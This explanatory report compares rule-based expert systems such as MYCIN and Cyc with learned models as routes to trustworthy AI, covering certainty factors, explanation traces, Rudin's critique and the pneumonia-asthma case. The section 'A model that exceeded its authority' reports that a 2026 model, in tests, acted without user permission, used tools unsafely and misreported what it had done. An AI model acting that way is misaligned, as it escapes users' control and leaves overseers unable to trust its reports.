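# Rule-based expert systems as a way to trustworthy AI, and their cost in performance

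## How a rule-based expert system works

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit, human-written knowledge, usually if-then rules, to the facts of a case. Researchers at Stanford University built the best-known early examples in the 1960s and 1970s, companies adopted the technique in the 1980s, and much business software still uses its descendants. Most of what people now call AI instead gets its behaviour from parameters that an algorithm has fitted to data, which nobody wrote and nobody can easily read.

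Expert systems still feature in arguments about trustworthy AI because people write their rules and can therefore read, check and correct them. But hand-written rules may also perform worse than learned parameters, take a lot of work to write, and look more dependable than they are. The strength of both arguments depends partly on how such a program gets from facts to advice.

The standard example is MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group began in 1972 to advise physicians on which organism was probably causing a bacterial infection and which drugs to give. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the project's papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, which is unusually frank about what went wrong. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system as a program designed to solve complex problems at an expert's level, be understandable to people, and take in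 new knowledge easily. Understandability was a requirement from the start because the designers thought physicians would not accept even good advice from a program that could not explain it.

### The parts

The rule base is the collection of if-then rules. MYCIN had about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule has a premise, which lists one or more conditions, and a conclusion.

Working memory holds the facts of the current case. It starts nearly empty and fills as the user answers questions and as rules add their conclusions. An entry in MYCIN's working memory contains an object, an attribute and a value (for example, this organism, shape, round), and a number for how strongly the evidence supports that value.

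The inference engine finds the rules that apply to the facts in working memory and draws their conclusions. It is general-purpose, so MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge. The Stanford group later gave the engine, without its medical rules, to other researchers as EMYCIN so that they could write rules for other fields.

The trace is the record of which rules fired, on which facts, to reach a conclusion. Any explanation an expert system can give comes from this record.

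A learned model has no counterpart to most of this. To build one for MYCIN's task, developers would collect records of many past infections in which a laboratory eventually confirmed the organism. A training algorithm would then repeatedly adjust the model's parameters until its outputs matched the confirmed answers as closely as possible. No single parameter means "round bacteria in chains are probably streptococci", although the model may well behave as if it had that rule. Correcting the model therefore requires more data, more training or a filter on the output, since there is no written rule to edit. Confidence in it comes mainly from testing it on cases not used in training. However, a learned model can pick up regularities that no expert has put into words.

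### Chaining forwards and backwards

Three of MYCIN's rules are enough to show the engine at work. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints two of them, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print the one about *Neisseria*. In slightly plainer English, and leaving out for the moment how certain each conclusion is, they run:

- Streptococcus rule: if the organism stains gram-positive, and it is round, and it grows in chains, then it is a streptococcus.
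- Neisseria rule: if the organism stains gram-negative, and it is round, then it is *Neisseria*.
- Throat rule: if the culture came from the throat, and the organism is a streptococcus, then its subtype is not group D.

(The gram stain is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups.)

Forward chaining starts from the facts. Suppose working memory holds four of them: gram-positive, round, grows in chains, throat culture. The engine compares every rule with these facts. The streptococcus rule matches, so it fires and adds "streptococcus" to working memory. The Neisseria rule does not fire because its condition about the stain is not met. The throat rule cannot fire at first because it needs the organism's identity. On the next pass, working memory contains that identity, so the rule fires and adds "not group D". The engine stops after a further pass in which no rule has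 anything to add.

Backward chaining starts from a question. Suppose the goal is the organism's subtype.

1. The engine searches for rules whose conclusions concern the subtype and finds the throat rule.
2. The throat rule has a condition about where the culture came from. No rule concludes that, so the program asks the physician, who answers "throat".
3. The throat rule also has a condition about the organism's identity. Two rules draw conclusions about identity, so identity becomes a subgoal.
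4. The engine takes up the streptococcus rule and asks for the stain, the shape and the growth pattern. The answers satisfy all three conditions, and "streptococcus" goes into working memory.
5. The engine tries the Neisseria rule as well, and drops it without a further question, since the physician has already reported a gram-positive stain.
6. Both conditions of the throat rule now hold. It fires, and the goal has an answer.

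Forward and backward chaining reach the same conclusion by the same logic, but they differ in what information they need and when. MYCIN mostly chained backwards, which suits a consultation because the physician has to answer only questions that bear on the current goal. It also tried every rule relevant to a goal instead of stopping at the first success, since most of its rules gave uncertain conclusions and a later rule might strengthen or weaken an earlier conclusion. The experts who supplied the rules were pleased that, as a result, they did not have to worry about the order in which they wrote them.

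### Asking MYCIN why and how

MYCIN could explain its reasoning because its explanation program read the same stored rules that its engine executed. Scott and colleagues report that the programmers assembled every rule from a library of 60 basic components, each of which had an English template with blanks. The program translated a rule into English by filling in the blanks, so nobody had to write a separate description of each rule, and a new rule made from the standard components was readable immediately.

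The trace was a tree of goals. Each node recorded one goal, whether the program had tried to reach it by asking the user or by trying rules, which rules had succeeded, and which condition had made each failed rule fail. When a rule's premise raised a new question, the program added that question as a new node underneath.

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program moves one step up the tree and displays the rule it is working on. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the infection began outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of gut bacteria. The consultation has already established the first three conditions. When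 the physician types WHY again, the program moves up another step, to the goal of identifying the organism, and displays the rule that connects the family to the organism's identity.

The HOW command moves the other way, down the tree. When the physician asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites Rule 027 and the strength of the rule's conclusion. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

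These answers are faithful because they report the computation that produced the advice, not a plausible story reconstructed afterwards. But they don't explain the rules themselves. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts that Randall Davis, who built much of the explanation facility, pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other things a person might mean by "why". In particular, it held no justifications for its rules, so it could tell a physician why it was using a rule but not why the rule was true. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* goes further, arguing that the rules left their underlying structure, strategy and supporting knowledge unstated, and that stating them would make the system easier to understand and modify.

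One MYCIN rule pointed to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* in burned patients, though several other organisms can also infect a burn. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the project's own review of how it handled uncertainty, the rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. That policy is sensible, but the number attached to the rule combined how likely the organism was with how dangerous it would be to miss, and a physician reading the trace could not separate the two.

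### Certainty factors

The experts who advised the MYCIN group usually said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, and rarely that it proved one. To represent this uncertainty, the designers gave each rule a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports or counts against the conclusion. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the conclusion, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it has no bearing. The streptococcus rule has a factor of 0.7, and the throat rule has 0.8.

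Facts in working memory also have certainty factors, because laboratory findings may be uncertain. The arithmetic takes two steps, which *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) explains.

When a single rule fires, its conclusion gets the rule's factor times the factor of its weakest condition. Say the stain is certain (1.0), the growth in chains fairly clear (0.9) and the round shape a little less so (0.8). The weakest condition stands at 0.8, so the evidence for streptococcus is

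0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

If any condition had been assigned a certainty factor of 0.2 or below, MYCIN would have treated it as false and ignored the rule. The threshold was a practical way to keep the program from repeatedly asking physicians about very weak leads.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Suppose another rule, resting on different evidence, supports streptococcus at 0.4. Then

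0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.56 + 0.176 = 0.736.

The evidence at 0.56 is 0.44 short of certainty, and the new evidence closes four tenths of that gap, which gives 0.736. The result is the same whichever rule fires first, and it can never exceed 1. Later rules then use this value. For a throat culture, the throat rule concludes "not group D" at 0.8 × 0.736, or about 0.59.

All this is easy to work through by hand, which was part of the appeal. The certainty factor on a rule stands for a *change* in belief, not a probability, so a factor of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such organisms turn out to be streptococci. For favourable evidence, the designers defined the factor as the rise in the hypothesis's probability divided by the largest rise possible. Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), a paper that first appeared in 1986, showed that this definition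 cannot be right, because the final probability can depend on the order in which the evidence is applied. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence have factors of +0.7 and −0.5, the probability ends at 0.41 when the favourable evidence is applied first and at 0.76 when the unfavourable evidence is applied first.

Heckerman then found an interpretation under which MYCIN's rule for combining evidence makes sense, and which exposes the rule's hidden assumption. For favourable evidence, the certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Certainty factors of 0.56 and 0.4 then correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.27 and 1.67. Their product is about 3.79, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.736, the same value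 MYCIN's formula gives. Under this interpretation, MYCIN's formula is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, an operation from ordinary probability theory.

Multiplying them is legitimate only if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, and also given its negation. Once one knows whether the organism is a streptococcus, learning one piece of evidence must not make the other more or less likely. Evidence often fails this test. In Heckerman's example, a listener hears from radio, television and a newspaper that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster, and then learns that all three took the story from the same source. The three reports should now count for little more than one, but the certainty-factor scheme combines them as if they were independent. If each report had a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined value would be 0.875.

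The independence assumptions behind certainty factors are harder to satisfy when there are more than two candidate answers, as there nearly always are in diagnosis. Heckerman gives the example of identifying an aircraft from its speed, size and heat plume. These clues might well be independent for any one type of aircraft, but they cannot also be independent for "every type except this one", because that group includes both small slow planes and large fast ones. The MYCIN group had adopted certainty factors partly to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions of the simple statistical programs of the day, but certainty factors required stronger assumptions.

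Another of Heckerman's examples shows how reading rules one at a time can miss an error. A householder has a rule that a burglar alarm is strong evidence of a burglary (0.99). He adds a rule that an earthquake sets off the alarm (0.95), and one that a radio report is nearly conclusive evidence of an earthquake (0.9998). Each rule is reasonable alone, but chained together they make a radio report of an earthquake evidence for a burglary, with a factor of about 0.94. In fact, an earthquake explains the alarm and makes a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglaries does not fix this, because that rule would also fire when no alarm had sounded. Getting every case right requires a rule for each combination of observations, which gives up the modularity that made the rules pleasant to write.

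MYCIN's developers knew much of this early. An internal memo of January 1976 outlined five alternative schemes, but the group adopted none of them, partly for lack of time but mostly because they judged the program's decisions excellent already. This choice had some justification. MYCIN recommended drugs to cover several of the most likely diagnoses, so it did not have to pick the single best one, and small errors in the numbers mattered less than they would elsewhere. A great many other programs borrowed MYCIN's arithmetic, and the same justification does not apply to all of them.

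### Reliable, verified, understandable, trusted

Much of the argument over expert systems comes from sliding between these four words.

A system is *reliable* if it gives good answers at a high and known rate on the cases it will handle in practice. Observing its performance shows whether it is reliable.

A system is *verified* if somebody has checked that it meets its written specification. *Validation* means checking that the system, and the specification itself, do what people need in the world. A program can pass the first check and fail the second, and MYCIN is an example. Before about 1977, it kept separate totals of the evidence for and against each hypothesis and subtracted the second from the first. If eight or nine rules supported an organism, bringing the total in favour to 0.999, and a single contrary rule then fired at 0.8, the difference was 0.199. This was just under the threshold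 of 0.2, so the program treated the organism as if it had no real evidence for it. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, this behaviour occasionally led MYCIN to wrong conclusions. The mistake was in the design, so a programmer checking the code against it would have found nothing wrong. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, replaced the subtraction with a formula that divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence then gives 0.199 / 0.2, or more than 0.99.

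A system is *understandable* if a person can follow how it gets from facts to conclusions. MYCIN was highly understandable, and equally so before and after van Melle's repair. Legible rules may make errors easier to find, but they can still be false. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* mentions collections of if-then rules on Babylonian clay tablets, which scribes had catalogued by about 650 BC. According to one of these rules, which is clear but false, a man who accidentally steps on a lizard and kills it will defeat his opponent.

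Physicians, pilots or regulators trust a system when they are willing to act on its output. They may trust it because it is reliable, because its explanations are fluent, or because the vendor is persuasive, and they may refuse to trust a system that performs better than they do. A trustworthy system is one that deserves trust. Whether an expert system deserves more trust than a learned model is a question about reliability, verification and validation, and a readable trace is useful but limited evidence on that question.

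### From DENDRAL to learned models

In his *Foreword* to the MYCIN book, Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems, though he added that its own laboratory would give DENDRAL that title. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL at Stanford in the mid-1960s. It worked out the structure of unknown organic molecules from the fragments a mass spectrometer recorded. Earlier AI research had mostly looked for general methods of problem-solving, and DENDRAL supported the view that detailed knowledge of one subject mattered more. Its rules were categorical, without degrees of certainty.

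MYCIN was first conceived as a program to monitor prescriptions and warn of unsuitable antibiotics, which would have required linking three separate Stanford computers. The group instead built a consultant that questioned the physician directly, which avoided the need for those links. Early in the project, the group also tried to store its medical knowledge as a network of linked concepts. It switched to rules partly because the two physicians supplying the knowledge, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, found chains of rules easier to understand and criticise.

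In the 1980s expert systems became an industry. Vendors sold "shells", inference engines whose rule base the customer filled in. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON, which configured computer orders, became the commercial showpiece. Governments in Japan and Europe funded large programmes, and the Cyc project set out to write down common sense. By the early 1990s the boom was over. Cheap personal computers had undercut the specialised machines that many of the systems ran on, experts' time had proved scarce and expensive, and large rule bases were hard to keep up to date. Some people concluded that expert systems had failed. Others replied that they had only stopped being a separate product, since rule engines had become an ordinary component of business software, and both accounts are partly true.

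The treatment of uncertainty also changed. Shortliffe had helped to invent certainty factors, but in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman recommended replacing them with belief networks, which are diagrams of how the variables in a problem depend on one another, with explicit probabilities attached. An expert can supply these probabilities, but an algorithm can also estimate them from records, and through the 1990s and 2000s the field put more and more of its effort into estimating them this way. Since the early 2010s, neural networks trained on very large data sets have become the dominant method in image recognition, speech and language, where decades of work on hand-written rules had fallen well short.

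## The case for building trust into the structure

Neural networks have succeeded with images, speech and language, but that does not settle whether anyone should rely on one to set bail or send a patient home. According to one school of thought, good test results are not enough for decisions like these. People should also be able to read the knowledge in a system and follow how the system used it, so its makers should build it out of readable parts. *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, calls this approach interpretability by design. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method tries to explain an opaque model after training.

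Some advocates of this approach are stricter than others about how a system gets its knowledge. Douglas Lenat, who led the Cyc project, wanted people to write it down by hand. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts rules found by an algorithm as long as people can read the result.

### Five properties claimed for rules

The case for rules bundles together five properties, which are worth separating because some are better founded than others.

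Every conclusion has a trace of the rules that led to it. A physician who doubted MYCIN's advice could use the trace to find the exact condition she disagreed with, such as a gram stain result that the laboratory had since corrected, and see which conclusions depended on it. A regulator investigating a bad outcome would have a record made at the time of the decision. Stan and colleagues list the path through the rules and a link to the system version in use among the minimum records an audit needs. They connect such records to the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties and to the reasons lenders must give when they refuse credit.

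Every rule has a known source, such as a particular expert, guideline or study. If a study turns out to be wrong, a hospital can look up the rules that came from it and withdraw them the same day. A regulator can ask who approved a rule and on what evidence. Training a neural network, by contrast, blends the influence of many examples into the same parameters. However, knowing a rule's source is not enough to justify it. MYCIN's rules came from known physicians but did not include the reasons behind them.

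A rule-based system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A patient's lawyer can rerun a disputed case and get the same answer, and a regulator who has tested one version of a rule base knows that its behaviour won't change until somebody edits it. This is the least distinctive of the five properties, because a neural network is also repeatable, or almost, if its operator freezes the parameters and turns off random sampling. Chatbots vary mostly because their vendors choose to sample at random and keep replacing the model.

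When a rule-based system makes an error, a programmer can follow the trace to the faulty rule and edit it, which changes every case that depended on that rule at once. A regulator could order a specific correction and then read the rule base to confirm that the vendor had made it. But some faults, like the one in Heckerman's burglar-alarm example, lie in how rules combine, so there is no single bad rule to fix.

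Finally, people can state the limits of a rule-based system's knowledge. Anyone who reads a rule base on bacterial infections can see that it has no rules about viruses. When no rule applies, the engine can return no conclusion instead of a best guess, and the user knows to ask somebody else. A regulator can approve the system only for a stated list of conditions. But the engine detects only whether a rule matches, so a rule will still fire on a case outside the intended scope if the case satisfies the rule's conditions.

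### What Lenat and Marcus ask of a trustworthy AI

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus make the fullest recent case for hand-written knowledge in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They argue that large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are untrustworthy, unstable and brittle because developers train them to be "plausible, but not necessarily correct".

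As an example of untrustworthiness, they describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. It cited a nonexistent article, naming a real journal and people who had published there. For instability, they cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that models' answers to questions such as whether a number is prime could change considerably from one month to the next. For brittleness, they report that ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

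Mistakes by the chatbots of 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Since then, developers have trained models much more on problems whose answers a program can check, which trains for correctness as well as plausibility. The part of the argument about auditability has held up better, because a language model's answer still does not come with a list of the facts and rules that produced it.

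Lenat and Marcus go on to list 16 capabilities that a general AI needs "if it is to be trusted where the cost of error is high". They fall roughly into these groups:

- Accounting for itself. The system should explain any answer, down to first principles if the user keeps asking why, and give the source of each piece of knowledge. It should also have an accurate picture of what it does not know.
- Reasoning in the ways people do: by deduction, by generalising from examples, by analogy, and by inferring the best explanation of what it observes.
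- Representing what people actually say. "Every Swede has a king" means one king for everybody, while "every Swede has a mother" does not mean one mother. The system also has to cope with hopes, beliefs and plans, and with statements that hold in one setting but not another.
- Changing its conclusions. It should weigh arguments for and against, withdraw an answer when new information undermines it, and in critical uses tell the people who received the old answer.
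- Working with people in practice, which takes in a model of what the user knows, ethical principles open to inspection, adequate speed, enough language and perception for the job, and broad knowledge.

Explanation is a demanding requirement. Lenat and Marcus admit that people mostly don't hold each other to it, although they expect it in science and in important decisions, such as those about a relative's medical care. Some of the other items have less to do with trust than with usefulness. Lenat and Marcus also concede that people completely trust a pocket calculator, which has almost none of the 16 capabilities, because they understand when and for what to use it. The list is a specification for a general AI, so a narrow expert system could deserve trust while lacking most of the capabilities on it.

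### A daughter's first step

Lenat and Marcus's worked example begins with one sentence: a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Nothing in the sentence mentions a smile, so the program has to get there from common-sense rules. Six are enough, and the argument runs:

1. The girl is the person's daughter, and a daughter is one of a person's children.
2. People love their children, so the parent loves her.
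3. People who see an event know who did what, so the parent knows that she walked.
4. She had never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the parent is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so the parent is smiling.

The engine proves that the parent is smiling by assuming the opposite. It adds this assumption to the facts and rules, then combines statements two at a time until it derives a contradiction. Because it takes the facts and rules as given, the assumption must be false. The chain of steps explains the conclusion, and anyone who doubts the conclusion can check each step for an error.

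Every step is logically sound, but the rules are true only by default. For example, some parents are estranged from their children, and some happy people are too busy filming to smile. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that the result is "just a strong argument" rather than a theorem. They add that logic can go wrong, especially over a long chain of steps that are each only usually true.

Doubt can build up quickly over a chain of rules. If each of the six rules holds in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six hold together in about 74% of cases (0.95⁶). Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step depended on a separate, independent rule that held 99% of the time, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). These figures are this report's own arithmetic and do not estimate Cyc's accuracy, since many steps in a real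 chain will be certain and the conclusion might be true even if a rule fails. They do show why a reader cannot judge how far to believe a conclusion from a complete trace of sound steps alone.

Cyc deals with this by gathering all the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer, then applying further rules about which kinds of argument to prefer. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc would conclude that Fred speaks Basque, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific, though the preference for specific rules is only a rule of thumb. The user can read the losing argument as well as the winning one, which is an advantage over a bare answer.

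### How Cyc tries to be both expressive and fast

To represent a sentence like "Putin wants the U.S. to be worried that China will blockade Taiwan", a program needs a logic in which statements can be about other statements. Reasoning in such a logic is extremely slow, so most symbolic systems use a simpler language that allows faster reasoning but cannot express much of what people say. Lenat and Marcus call this simpler language "baby-talk" and think a system limited to it cannot be a trustworthy general AI.

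Cyc's designers separated what the system knows from how it reasons. Every assertion has a form in CycL, a logic about as expressive as English, and people write and check that form. Cyc can also store the same assertion in other forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner that is fast on one kind of problem. It had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains of location. To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general-purpose prover would have to go through dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. The specialised reasoner has computed all such chains in advance, so it looks up the answer in one step. Other reasoners solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

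Cyc works on a problem by running the most efficient reasoner that can make some progress, then repeating the process on what remains until it has an answer or runs out of its allotted time. The general-purpose prover was supposed to be the last resort. Lenat reports in a footnote that over a million queries in a row had used it and all had timed out, so his team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect they noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

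This is good engineering, but it weakens two of the five properties. When Cyc returns no answer, a user can't tell whether its knowledge doesn't support one or whether no specialised reasoner found the argument in time. Because of the time budget, Cyc might answer a question on a fast computer but not on a slow one. The specialised reasoners also add a great deal of code that somebody has to check against the logic it replaces.

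In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) accept Lenat and Marcus's requirements but object that Cyc is proprietary and complex. They propose s(CASP), an open-source program that chains backwards from a question, as MYCIN did, using a few general mechanisms. They also add two requirements to the 16: that the system can detect inconsistencies in its knowledge, and that it can reason through alternative sets of assumptions. When s(CASP) cannot establish a claim, it can produce a trace for the negated claim, so it can justify a "no" as well as a "yes". The paper's range of applications, including an adviser on chronic heart failure, shows that the approach is feasible, but not that it scales to the breadth of Cyc, whose rules were written by hand over four decades.

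### Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it is a mistake to train the most accurate model available and add an explanation afterwards. By "black box" she means a model that is either secret or too complicated for a person to understand.

An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, because the simpler model would be readable and behave the same way. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of people, nobody can tell which 10% it is wrong for.

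An explanation can match every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, an explanation model could match the predictions closely using the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black". A judge or defendant who read this would wrongly believe that the original model used race. MYCIN's trace could not misdescribe the calculation in this way, because it recorded the calculation itself.

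Rudin's main example of a black box is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The score leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges have to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. The score also depends on more than 130 factors that people type in. Rudin writes that if they get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

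COMPAS shows that hand-written knowledge is not enough if it is kept secret. Experts designed COMPAS, and no standard machine-learning algorithm produced it. Rudin thinks that people could understand it if the company published it, so it is a black box only because it is secret. A vendor that keeps its rule base secret gives the people affected by it none of the benefits listed above, even if the rules are well written.

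Rudin wants to replace black boxes with models like the three-rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A defendant could check the prediction by hand and object in court to the use of age or sex. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

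Large expert systems have trouble meeting her standard of readability. She prefers short models because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and she criticizes older rule-learning methods that might use 200 conditions where five would do. MYCIN had almost 500 rules, too many by that standard for anyone to take in as a whole. But she allows that a large set of rules can still give a short explanation for each case, which is closer to what MYCIN offered.

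Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and questions whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It points out that the field grew up around handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single mistake does little harm. Both of Rudin's proposals depend heavily on how often a readable model can match a black box, and neither addresses what a hospital should do when the black box would save more lives.

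### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a group of American researchers who faced roughly that choice in the mid-1990s. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home.

The researchers compared several kinds of learned model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each factor a weight. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On a second dataset, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

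Another program in the comparison learned if-then rules from the data. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule assigned a *lower* risk of dying to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. This pattern was in the records because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

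The records showed how likely patients were to die after the care they had received, but the hospital needed to know how likely they were to die if it sent them home. A model that predicted the first risk perfectly would have led the hospital to send people with asthma home. Testing on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because those records had the same pattern. Deleting the asthma rule would probably have made the test score slightly worse.

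The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe in the records because they received prompt treatment, and nobody would think to check. So the researchers chose logistic regression for patients instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

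The case is probably the best evidence for this school of thought, since a readable model exposed a dangerous error that an accuracy test would have missed. But no patients were treated on the network's advice, so nobody knows whether the less accurate model led to better outcomes. The rules also revealed only part of the problem. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the 1990s rule-learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, where the records contained similar misleading patterns. The researchers noticed these only decades later, when they fitted a newer kind of readable model to the data.

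The asthma example also supports readable models rather than hand-written ones, because an algorithm found the asthma rule. A physician writing rules from experience would never have written it, so a traditional expert system would have avoided this mistake, but its author would not have discovered the pattern either.

### A model that exceeded its authority

A more recent case involves a model's actions rather than its predictions. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out long tasks with little human help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, gives two reasons. In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had and hadn't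 done.

Both failures fit the argument for built-in structure rather well. If a model's limits exist only as tendencies in its parameters, its developer can measure how often it stays within them but cannot identify the part of the model that enforces them. Developers could inspect a written list of permitted tools enforced by separate software. A log kept by ordinary software would not depend on the model to report its own actions accurately.

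But OpenAI caught the problem in testing before release, and nobody has written a rule base that can do the work GPT-6.1 Astra was built for. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Limits are also harder to write than they sound. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and stopping it from giving up whenever a task gets difficult. It is easy to write a rule that forbids a particular website, but much harder to write an if-then rule for whether the user would have minded a step that nobody thought to mention.

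## The case for learned models and testing

Most people can sense when a colleague will object to a decision, but few could write down how they do it. The case for learned models usually starts with skills like this, which are hard to capture in written rules. Supporters accept that nobody can read a learned model, and base their trust in it on how often it is right.

### Knowledge that experts cannot state

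Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up the difficulty as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can recognise a friend's face among a million strangers without being able to say how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, brothers who both taught at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (1986) that expert systems were limited because their builders had misunderstood expertise. The builders assumed, as the brothers thought Socrates had, that experts follow rules abstracted from many cases. The brothers thought that learning runs the other way, from rules to cases. Stuart Dreyfus's later summary of their theory, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), begins with the novice, who is taught to look for features that a beginner can recognise. A learner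 driver, for instance, can read a speedometer and obey a rule about when to change gear. By the fifth stage, expertise, the driver sees what the situation calls for and does it. Experts still deliberate when they have time, but they do so to improve their intuition rather than replace it.

If an expert's skill doesn't consist of rules, interviewing experts is a poor way to get rules for a program. They will recite what they learned as beginners, and the resulting program will perform only about as well as a diligent student. Adding more rules won't improve it much.

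Hubert Dreyfus took the argument too far when he claimed that computers could never drive cars, a claim the philosopher Lowney recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* (2026). Dreyfus reasoned that driving depends on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, but their engineers relied heavily on networks trained on examples, so his premise has held up better than his conclusion. In *AI and Body Knowing* (2026), Lowney calls recent progress in AI a "strong validation" of Polanyi.

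The five-stage theory describes how acquiring a skill feels, and psychologists have disputed it. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) accuse one critic, Fernand Gobet, of reading the theory selectively and misrepresenting it. Even an accurate description of how expertise feels would be weak evidence about what a program needs to match an expert's results.

Kurt Fenstermacher argued in a 2005 paper, excerpted in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, that an expert's inability to explain some knowledge does not show that nobody can represent it formally. A physicist can write the equations for balancing a bicycle, for example, even though cyclists usually can't explain how they do it. Expert intuition may also be less reliable than it seems. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London notes that professionals routinely overestimate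 their own skill at diagnosis and prediction, and undervalue the statistical formulas that often outperform them. Such formulas can be fully explicit, although their weights usually come from data rather than from interviews with experts.

The tacit-knowledge argument is very strong for recognizing faces, scans and voices, where nobody can state the rules, and weak for anything that people designed themselves. Tax thresholds, for example, are written in law. The rules of Rubik's Cube are also easy to state, although researchers have trained a neural network on billions of examples to solve it. Medicine involves both explicit knowledge, such as a table of dangerous drug combinations, and mostly tacit knowledge, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a patient looks ill.

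### The bitter lesson

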